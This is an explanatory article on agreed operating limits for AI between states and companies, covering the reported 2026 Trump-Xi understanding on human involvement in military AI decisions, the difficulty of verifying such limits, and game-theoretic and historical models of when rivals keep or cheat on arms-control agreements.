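# Agreed limits on AI systems that neither side can fully check

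## What is agreed and what is left unchecked

States and companies sometimes agree to limit what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do, where it may operate, how much computing power may go into training it, or when its developer may release it. Such a restriction is an operating limit, and the states or companies that accept it are its parties. The idea comes from arms control. A satellite can photograph a missile, but much of AI is software, so the parties to an operating limit often cannot tell whether the others are keeping it. A recent example is the understanding that, by the American account, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping reached when they met in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

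### One interview, three wordings

The public learned of the understanding on 20 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had sat beside Trump as the meeting opened, told the business channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He ranked this among the major achievements of the trip. He described the agreement in three different ways during the interview, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). He immediately added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without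 a human being involved".

The three wordings set different rules. Suppose an officer orders a swarm of drones into the air, and software then picks every target. The first wording forbids this because the software makes military decisions without a human. The last allows it because a human launched the operation. Under the middle one, the answer depends on whether a single swarm is a "major" action, and Bessent did not say what "major" means or what counts as being involved. The Czech news portal Centrum.cz asked in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether it is enough for a commander to approve the whole operation, or whether he must confirm each strike.

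The Chinese account is even less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency's report from the day of the meeting, Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents the call as Xi's own. The only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them. None of this contradicts Bessent, since a government that wants AI under human control presumably wants that in wartime too, but Xi's call is too general to commit either country to anything specific.

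No published document sets out the agreement. On 20 November Washington had yet to publish any account of the talks, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The following week VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the meeting. Washington had published a record of Xi's state visit in September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On 28 November neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The public account therefore rests on a cabinet member's recollection of a conversation, and he has an interest in presenting the trip as a success.

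### The nuclear statement of 2024

Xi had held a similar meeting with Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, in Lima on 16 November 2024, and that time the result was put in writing. In its readout (the official summary of a meeting), the White House (2024) wrote that both men affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry published almost the same sentence. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two texts one after the other.

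The next sentence of the American readout says that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. The Chinese readout has no such line. So in 2024, as in 2026, the broader language about military AI appears only in the American version. The sentence on nuclear weapons remains the only commitment on military AI that both governments have published in matching words.

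The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves out everything that informs that decision, which is where militaries have the most use for AI. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* expects AI to play a larger part in supporting the people who make nuclear decisions, and lists better early warning among the possible benefits. If an AI warning system mistook sensor errors for incoming missiles and a president, believing it, ordered a launch, the commitment would not be broken, because a human made the decision.

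The statement also does not define human control or provide a way to check it, and the other seven nuclear-armed states are not parties to it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* that the statement was not binding and that a formal agreement would still have to define autonomy. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also claimed little for it. "You need to start somewhere," he told reporters in Lima (White House, 2024). He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to a machine, and he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward. Eighteen months later, the South China Morning Post was still describing more detailed talks on the 2024 understanding as a possibility.

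Some of this vagueness made agreement possible. Definitions are contentious. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that Russia, for example, opposes writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because it says they have no clear meaning in international law. Two leaders who want a quick result will find it easier to agree on a principle than on its content. But the vagueness later makes it harder to work out whether the other side has kept its word. VOA's expert, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects problems on the battlefield as well. Without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, he warns, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

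### Monitoring, verification, confidence-building and enforcement

People often use "verification" to mean any of four separate activities. The Shenzhen understanding would need all four, but the two presidents publicly provided for none of them.

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party does. The American and Chinese militaries already monitor each other. Their satellites photograph exercises, their listening stations record radio traffic, and their analysts read budgets, speeches and procurement notices. Arms controllers use the term "national technical means" for a state's own sensors and intelligence, used without the other side's consent. This monitoring began before Shenzhen and will continue whatever happens to the understanding.

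Verification is judging, from that information, whether the party keeps its commitment. Suppose a satellite photographs two hundred drones leaving a Chinese airfield. An American analyst who sees the image knows that the drones flew. To judge whether China kept the Shenzhen understanding, she would also have to know whether a person approved the mission, whether that approval amounted to involvement, and whether the mission was major. China could in principle answer the first question by opening its command post to inspectors, which no military is eager to do. But even an analyst who sat in the command post and read every order could not answer the other two, because the presidents have not said what would count as a breach.

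A confidence-building measure lowers mistrust without proving compliance. For example, China might warn the United States before a large drone exercise, perhaps over the AI incident channel announced in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). American commanders would then be less likely to mistake the exercise for an attack, but they would not learn from the warning whether people or an AI system were choosing the targets.

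Enforcement is whatever a party does to punish a breach. Washington could refuse licences for chip sales to China, and Beijing could hold back critical minerals. Bessent named no penalty, though, and both governments already use these measures for other purposes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries protested, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A restriction already in force does little to deter future cheating. A government can also enforce without verifying, by retaliating when it only suspects a breach, but it may then punish a party that was keeping its word.

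### Four kinds of limit, and who accepts them

When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether "nuclear risk reduction" meant arms control, he said that arms control is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. The Lima and Shenzhen commitments are risk reduction, which is one reason they contain nothing to count. Other AI agreements could include things to count, so it helps to sort agreements by what they restrict.

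Limits on use restrict what a system may do. Under the Shenzhen understanding, for example, AI may help to plan or fight, but it may not take a major military action on its own. A limit on place and duration restricts where and when a system may operate. Two navies might agree to keep unmanned vessels out of a marked stretch of sea during a month of exercises. A limit on compute caps the computing power that goes into AI, for example by limiting the number of calculations in any one training run. A limit on release before testing requires a developer to hold back a new model until somebody, ideally an outsider, has examined it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

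An operating limit is one that its parties have accepted, so each may expect the other to keep to it. The American chip rules of November limit compute in a loose sense, but the United States imposed them and China objected. China would not be breaking its word by finding a way round them, because it never agreed to them.

Agreements between two states are the familiar kind, and the hardest, because no court or police force has authority over both states. A company and a government can also agree on a limit, for instance in a contract that bars a defence ministry from certain uses of the company's model. The government can pass laws and demand the company's records, but the company may see nothing of what the government does with the model once it is running on a classified network. Rival companies can also promise each other that they will test their models before release, for example. Each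 then depends on what it can learn about its competitors' unreleased work.

An agreement between states also raises the question of whether the party is the country or the person leading it. According to NDTV, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office. If the two leaders reach only a spoken understanding, a successor may have to ask them what they meant, whereas a signed text would at least record what the country promised.

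### Why computing power leaves traces

In AI, "compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models. The kind of model behind a chatbot starts as billions of more or less random numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over and over until the model's output comes close to the examples it is learning from. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months.

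Chips on that scale are hard to hide. Very few firms can make the best ones, and the chips then have to be shipped and housed in a building with power lines and cooling equipment. A large building of this kind can draw as much electricity as a city. Each of these steps leaves a record or a physical mark that an outsider has some chance of finding, such as a sales licence, a construction site on a satellite image, a new substation, or heat.

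Bessent said in his interview that Chinese orders had been sparse for the H200, the most advanced chip that China may buy from the American maker Nvidia under licence. He knew this because buyers need a licence. He had no comparable information about the agreement on military decisions. He could report what the presidents said, but not how either would learn what the other's army was doing.

A requirement that an officer approve each strike by an armed drone is hard to verify because it limits how the drone operates, not its hardware. A drone that waits for approval before it fires can have the same airframe, sensors and onboard computer as one that does not. The only difference may be a software setting, which satellites cannot detect and a technician can change in minutes, then change back before an inspector arrives. Even a complete log of approvals would establish only that somebody pressed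 a button, not that an officer considered each target, since an officer could approve forty targets in forty seconds.

Compute is also hard to check fully. China is building its own chips, which need no American licence, and Chinese firms can rent computing power in data centres abroad that other companies own. Images from above can't show whether a data centre is training a weapons model or recommending videos. Still, there is some evidence about compute, and investigators can try to narrow the gaps in it. In Shenzhen, the presidents chose to limit how AI is used, and there may be hardly any evidence for checking a limit of that kind.

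Both armies have now made a promise that either could break without the other seeing it. They may still keep it, as other rivals have kept theirs, but it is an open question what would make them do so when nobody can fully check.

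## When keeping a limit pays better than cheating

Even a modest chance of being caught can deter a government from cheating if the consequences are serious enough. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, offers a way to calculate how large that chance must be.

Take one party to an operating limit and put a number on three possible results. C is what the party gets if both sides cooperate and keep the limit. B is what it gets from a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden move past the limit, if the other side doesn't respond in time. P, for punishment, is what it gets if the other side discovers the breakout in time and responds. Cheating is tempting only if B is larger than C, and discovery hurts only if P is smaller than C. Now let q be the chance of timely discovery. A party that cheats gets P with probability q and B the rest of the time, so on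 average it gets qP + (1 − q)B. It does at least as well by keeping its word if that average is no higher than C, which rearranges to:

q ≥ (B − C) / (B − P)

Suppose cooperation is worth 10, an unanswered breakout 14 and a punished one 4. Cheating gains a government 4 if it goes unanswered, and punishment would take away 10, so a 40 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. If the value of an unanswered breakout rises to 30, the required chance rises to 77 percent. If the value stays at 14 but the response is so weak that a punished breakout is still worth 9, the required chance is 80 percent. If a punished breakout is worth 10 or more, even certain discovery won't deter cheating, because the response leaves the cheat no worse off than if it had cooperated.

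Discovery also has to come early enough. If the cheating party already has a decisive lead when the other side notices, it gets B. The time available to discover a breakout and respond to it is called the response window, and much of the difficulty with AI comes from how short that window might be.

### What detection costs

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies this bet to a pause in AI development. His model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both have agreed to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research, but either could restart in secret. Much of the setting comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose "Plan A" has the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

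In the payoffs, a country's survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries split that control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, in which case the first takes all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe, such as a loss of control over the AI, wipes out the value of both survival and strategic control. Its probability is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

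| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond (B) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (P) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Advancing is worth 3.2 and pausing 2.5 if the rival pauses, and the values fall to 1.0 and 0.6 if the rival advances. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries advance and get 1.0 each when they could have had 2.5 each by both pausing. A country that discovers its rival has broken the pause punishes it by restarting its own programme. This threat is credible because racing gives the country 1.0 and waiting only 0.6.

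With these payoffs, the required chance of timely detection is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. The threshold is this low because a side that cheats gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. It would need to succeed more than about two times in three to come out ahead.

The same figure means 68 percent of attempted breakouts would succeed. Monitoring at this level makes cheating a bad bet for a government that judges the odds correctly. It offers much less protection against one that overestimates its own secrecy, or whose leader likes taking risks.

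The next step is to turn a chance of detection into an amount of monitoring. Gan assumes that inspectors come across evidence of a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they find nothing during a response window of w months is then e^(−mw), so the chance that they find something in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this against the required 32 percent gives a lower bound on monitoring:

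m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(B − P) / (C − P)]

The logarithm comes to 0.383. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, which is far longer than the window. But they will sometimes find it early, and that chance is enough to deter cheating.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because the countries have to pay for it and can refuse. Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27m, in the same units as the payoffs. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than an open race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. An agreement can hold if deterring cheating takes no more monitoring than that. At the start of the pause, it takes somewhat less.

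The most monitoring that either country would agree to buy is too little for real security, since it would catch a breakout in time only about 49 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting a breakout's chance of success from 68 to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence does.

### Why the agreement runs out

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. In the model, total compute doubles every six months and a country's research capacity doubles every year. Neither country may use the new chips to advance, so the gap between them stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating in the second year has far more compute available than one that starts on the first day.

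On the first day of the pause, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. It has to close the rest of the gap with its own research, which is slow at first but speeds up with more compute. After two years of pause, the follower's own research runs four times as fast, and the catch-up time has fallen to 5.74 months.

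| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed for deterrence | Value of cooperation after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting the leader's own programme. The required chance of detection stays at 32 percent, but inspectors have less time to achieve it as the window shrinks, so more of them are needed. Once the last column falls below 1.0, the value of an open race, the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The two bounds meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long, whereas Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

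An agreement that sets one detection standard for its whole term therefore gets weaker over time. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme are fast enough if it starts on the first day of the pause, but a follower that starts one a year later will overtake the leader before the inspectors report. The parties could require faster detection each year or schedule an earlier restart.

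Cheaper monitoring helps most. If its cost halves, the agreement can hold through month 31.8, after which too little of the example's 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If its cost doubles, the countries never sign. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, the agreement can hold only through month 10.9, instead of month 18.9.

The parties can also make the agreement worth more. Gan supposes that they commit to equal safety research and verify it along with the pause. His simulation suggests that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by about a third. In the game, that reduction lowers the risk from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Even this small gain makes cheating less tempting and inspections more worthwhile, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

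An agreement is harder to reach and keep between more equal rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, without any copying. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country will buy unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If the two are also level in capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. The agreement can hold until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but it can't start if six months is enough. A narrowing gap between the United States and China could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though it might be expected to make an equal bargain easier.

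### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates are less certain than they look because they depend on Gan's values for survival and control, which he says no evidence guides. If control is worth 8 instead of 4 and everything else stays the same, then by his formulas the required chance of detection rises from 32 to 50 percent, the shortest workable window grows to 8.9 months, and the agreement runs out around month 11.

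His results are even more sensitive to the risk of catastrophe. The game's figures of 10, 20 and 40 percent represent the danger that governments perceive. His simulation of the same scenario gives a risk of 80 percent if both countries race and 2.3 percent if both keep a 36-month pause. At those risks, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster. The follower can predict this, so the leader's threat to restart no longer deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement runs out at month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for inspections almost immediately. Depending on the risk, the same model therefore allows an agreement of about 19 months, four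 months or almost no time at all.

Gan treats the leader as beaten once the follower overtakes its frozen models. Yet in his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breakout therefore benefits the follower only if it can do something valuable with a temporary lead.

The model also leaves out false alarms, because every finding in it is true and public. Its inspections use up resources but never expose military secrets, although the risk of exposing them is a common reason for refusing inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* is a preprint by a single author. He discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all its output.

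The right numbers would not be enough to produce an agreement. If both countries are racing, neither gains by changing course alone, so racing remains an equilibrium. If each expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, even with affordable inspectors in place.

The conclusion that a limit becomes harder to sustain over time is much better supported than the specific dates. As long as the follower's capacity for research grows while the leader stands still, its catch-up time must fall, whatever the payoffs. A limit on training alone is therefore weaker than one that also stops the parties from adding chips, since a country that can't add chips has no growing reserve to cheat with. Doubling the time that full-speed development would take, from 18 to 36 months, moves the last workable date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

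### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

All of this assumes that B is larger than C, so that a country would cheat if it were sure of getting away with it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute that assumption for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Americans who want to race for ASI usually argue that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is a mistake. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the handful of people in charge could overthrow the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

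If they are right, a country would rather live with mutual restraint than win the race, and C is larger than B. The required chance of detection is then zero, because a country gains nothing by cheating on a rival that holds back. Countries may still race because they fear the other side is already racing, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their text.) Holding back is better on average if a country thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

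Inspections in a prisoner's dilemma deter a government that would like to cheat, while in a trust dilemma they reassure one that would like to comply. A country that is complying in a trust dilemma also has good reason to let its rival see that it is. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

But the one-in-nine figure depends on the paper's choice of a wide gap between 10 and 1, and another example in the same paper gives the opposite result. In that example, the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead. On those figures, it would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too, and weak verification is unlikely to provide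 that much confidence. The example leaves out the danger of war, which would make going ahead less attractive. Still, calling the race a trust dilemma doesn't settle how much verification is enough.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is more pessimistic. In its model, two countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking at most economic and military tasks, at either a normal pace or a faster and riskier one. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying, the countries tend to hurry, even where both would be better off slowing down together. When the perceived risks outweigh the advantage, cooperation becomes more stable in this model too. The model is pessimistic partly because it assumes that exactly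 one of the countries will develop AGI. That rules out a world without AGI, the outcome that Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this comparison. Each country either pauses or races, and racing and winning carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with the paper's measure of technological uncertainty set to its low value, the formulas predict a race if the countries consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, and above that each would pause whatever the other did. If losing the race is less bad, the thresholds fall to roughly 0.8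 and 5.9.

A government that fears human extinction will presumably put the figure well above 1.6, and one that sees AI as something like a better fighter jet will put it below. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising, citing expert statements, polls and new government institutes. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model also depends on what the people deciding believe, and the polls and statements don't show what Trump or Xi believes.

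*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, likewise finds that shared risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. Each side's beliefs about the other also matter. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to ASI, but it may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. American talk of a race could help to start one in a trust dilemma, but it would make little difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because China would be racing anyway.

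### The odds that a cheat needs

A simpler test comes from an appendix to Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on AI chips with a built-in device for proving how their owners use them. Aarne and Petrie set the value of continued cooperation at 1. A country that loses the race, or suffers a catastrophe along with everyone else, gets 0. Cheating leads to a race once the other side notices, and the agreement is stable if

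value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the first two terms multiply to 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9). Cheating is then better than keeping the limit only if the cheating side has more than a 74 percent chance of winning, or odds of nearly three to one. That chance depends on how soon the other side notices. If it notices at once, the two sides start the race roughly level and the cheating side's chance stays near 50 percent, which makes cheating worth about 0.68, compared with 1 for keeping the limit. If it notices late, the cheating side has already built up a lead. Aarne and Petrie think it plausible that their chips would reveal a violation early enough to keep the odds below three to one.

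The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If that value is 2, a 56 percent chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie also admit that they treat conquest by a rival as no better than extinction. Most governments would disagree, and a country that expects to survive defeat has less to fear from a race. The appendix also contains an error. Its condition implies that cheating is never worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 minus 1 divided by the value of winning, but the printed cut-off is 1 divided by that value. For a value of 1.5, the printed formula gives two thirds instead of one third.

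The same arithmetic applies when a country decides whether to join. A leading country with an 80 percent chance of winning an open race would value the race at 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to make up the difference. It would be strange for the weaker side to compensate the stronger one for stopping, but the concessions needed might be small.

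### The same test for the Shenzhen promise

In these models, fear of a common catastrophe gives each side much of its reason to keep the limit. It would be a weaker reason to keep the promise that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen. An army that lets software launch an operation might start a war by accident, which would endanger both sides, but less than losing control of a superintelligence. The chance of detection is also low. If it is 5 percent, the condition at the start of this section requires the gain from cheating to be no more than one nineteenth of the loss from discovery.

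In peacetime, keeping the promise might well leave each army better off than cheating, because neither has much to gain from a machine that starts an attack nobody ordered. In a war, the gain from cheating might be large, because software that doesn't wait for an officer could react in seconds. The punishment would also be smaller, since the other side would already be fighting and would have little left to threaten. If this reasoning is right, the promise is easiest to keep when it restricts almost nothing either army wants to do.

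## Why rivals refuse inspection, and which limits can be seen without it

Governments that refuse inspectors usually worry about what the inspectors might learn. Someone who comes to count missiles also sees where the gates are, how many guards are on duty and what is in the next shed, all of which would be useful to an attacker. Governments seldom refuse because of the price, unlike the two countries in Gan's model, which stop buying inspections when the price gets too high.

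In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), political scientists Coe and Vaynman built a theory of arms control on this worry. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, although rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would secretly cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that isn't cheating can prove it by letting the other side inspect, and they set out to explain why so few states do.

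Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In any given period, a secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success would leave the cheat better off by G than it would be after getting caught and punished. An agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer up to the whole of this saving, S, as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons. If the attempt fails, the other side still detects it with probability τ, and the cheat loses the reward in that case too. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if

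[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and an attempt costs 0.5. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the watching state needs at least a 17 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the minimum rises to 44 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and it corresponds to the 32 percent in Gan's model.

The chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating, and satellites and spies may be enough to provide it. If they aren't, the observed state has to open its territory to inspection, and more access improves the watching state's prospects in a war. The second requirement, security, is that access must stay below the point where the watching state would do better to attack, or to arm against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the agreement. If deterrence takes a 44 percent chance of detection,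 but inspections become dangerous once they provide a 30 percent chance, then no level of inspection satisfies both sides and they make no agreement.

This clash is the transparency-security trade-off. In the model, the two states would always reach an agreement without it, however tempting it was to cheat, because the observed state could open up as far as necessary and lose nothing. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that may both arm, and the main results still hold.

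### Palaces, warships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing international inspectors. The United States took this as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect his life. The United States was then trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had to search Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving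 in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

The great powers faced a milder version of this problem between the world wars. They agreed to limit battleships and other large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build in open dockyards where spies could see them. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription had men with military training in every civilian trade. Inspectors could have checked such limits, and in the 1920s Allied inspectors did check them in defeated Germany, to the satisfaction of both Britain and France. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material were so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and if France had seen how little Britain had, it would have stopped believing Britain's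 promise to defend it.

The United States and the Soviet Union overcame the trade-off during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a limit on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape satellites. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then worked out what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories and concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. The INF Treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, avoided general access. For one production plant, American negotiators devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. They knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the risk acceptable.

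These cases involve different periods and weapons, so the trade-off is probably not peculiar to one rivalry. It is less clear how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show what share of failed agreements the trade-off explains. They also judge the danger of inspection by what officials believed at the time, and officials may cite security when they have other reasons. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet leadership came to think its military had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

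Many negotiations never reach an argument about inspectors. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that governments today much want arms control, even before they consider the technical difficulties. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic political uncertainty, from a change of leader or social unrest, can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

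### Telling a weapon from its civilian twin

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, but some pairs look more alike than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two properties that people usually group together as "dual use".

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical appearance, how far the two development paths differ, where and how states deploy the technology, and how fast an owner could convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, a state needs closer monitoring to catch a rival's violation.

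Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use a technology, and how cheaply they can adopt more of it. When integration is high, an inspector who looks at one item learns about many others. A visit to a civilian drone factory, for example, might reveal trade secrets about batteries and how the country would produce military drones in a war. Nuclear technology is less integrated, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks.

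Vaynman and Volpe then went through every technology they could identify as a modern weapon or weapon platform, 24 in all. Some changed character over time, so they coded 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Agreements, with various kinds of monitoring |
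| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, often without inspections or with restricted ones |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, early rockets | Mixed, with intrusive inspections for nuclear technology |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology after 1970 | Almost no agreements |

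They call the last row the "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviet side wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By then satellites served so many military and commercial purposes that the Reagan administration considered inspections an unacceptable risk.

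The pattern fits the theory, but five episodes are few, and the one agreement in the dead zone, the ban on biological weapons, shows how hard the theory would be to refute. Vaynman and Volpe count the ban as support because it had serious verification problems. They also say, sensibly, that technology is only one influence on whether states agree, but this makes the cause of any single failure hard to identify.

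In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of long-range missiles, but a few years later they agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles themselves. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched space rockets and nuclear missiles from similar pads, often with the same boosters. By the end of the decade the missiles were going into hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed above ground, so an analyst could tell them apart. For AI, the first explanation suggests investing in sensors, and the second suggests that the parties could make checking easier by keeping military and civilian systems visibly separate.

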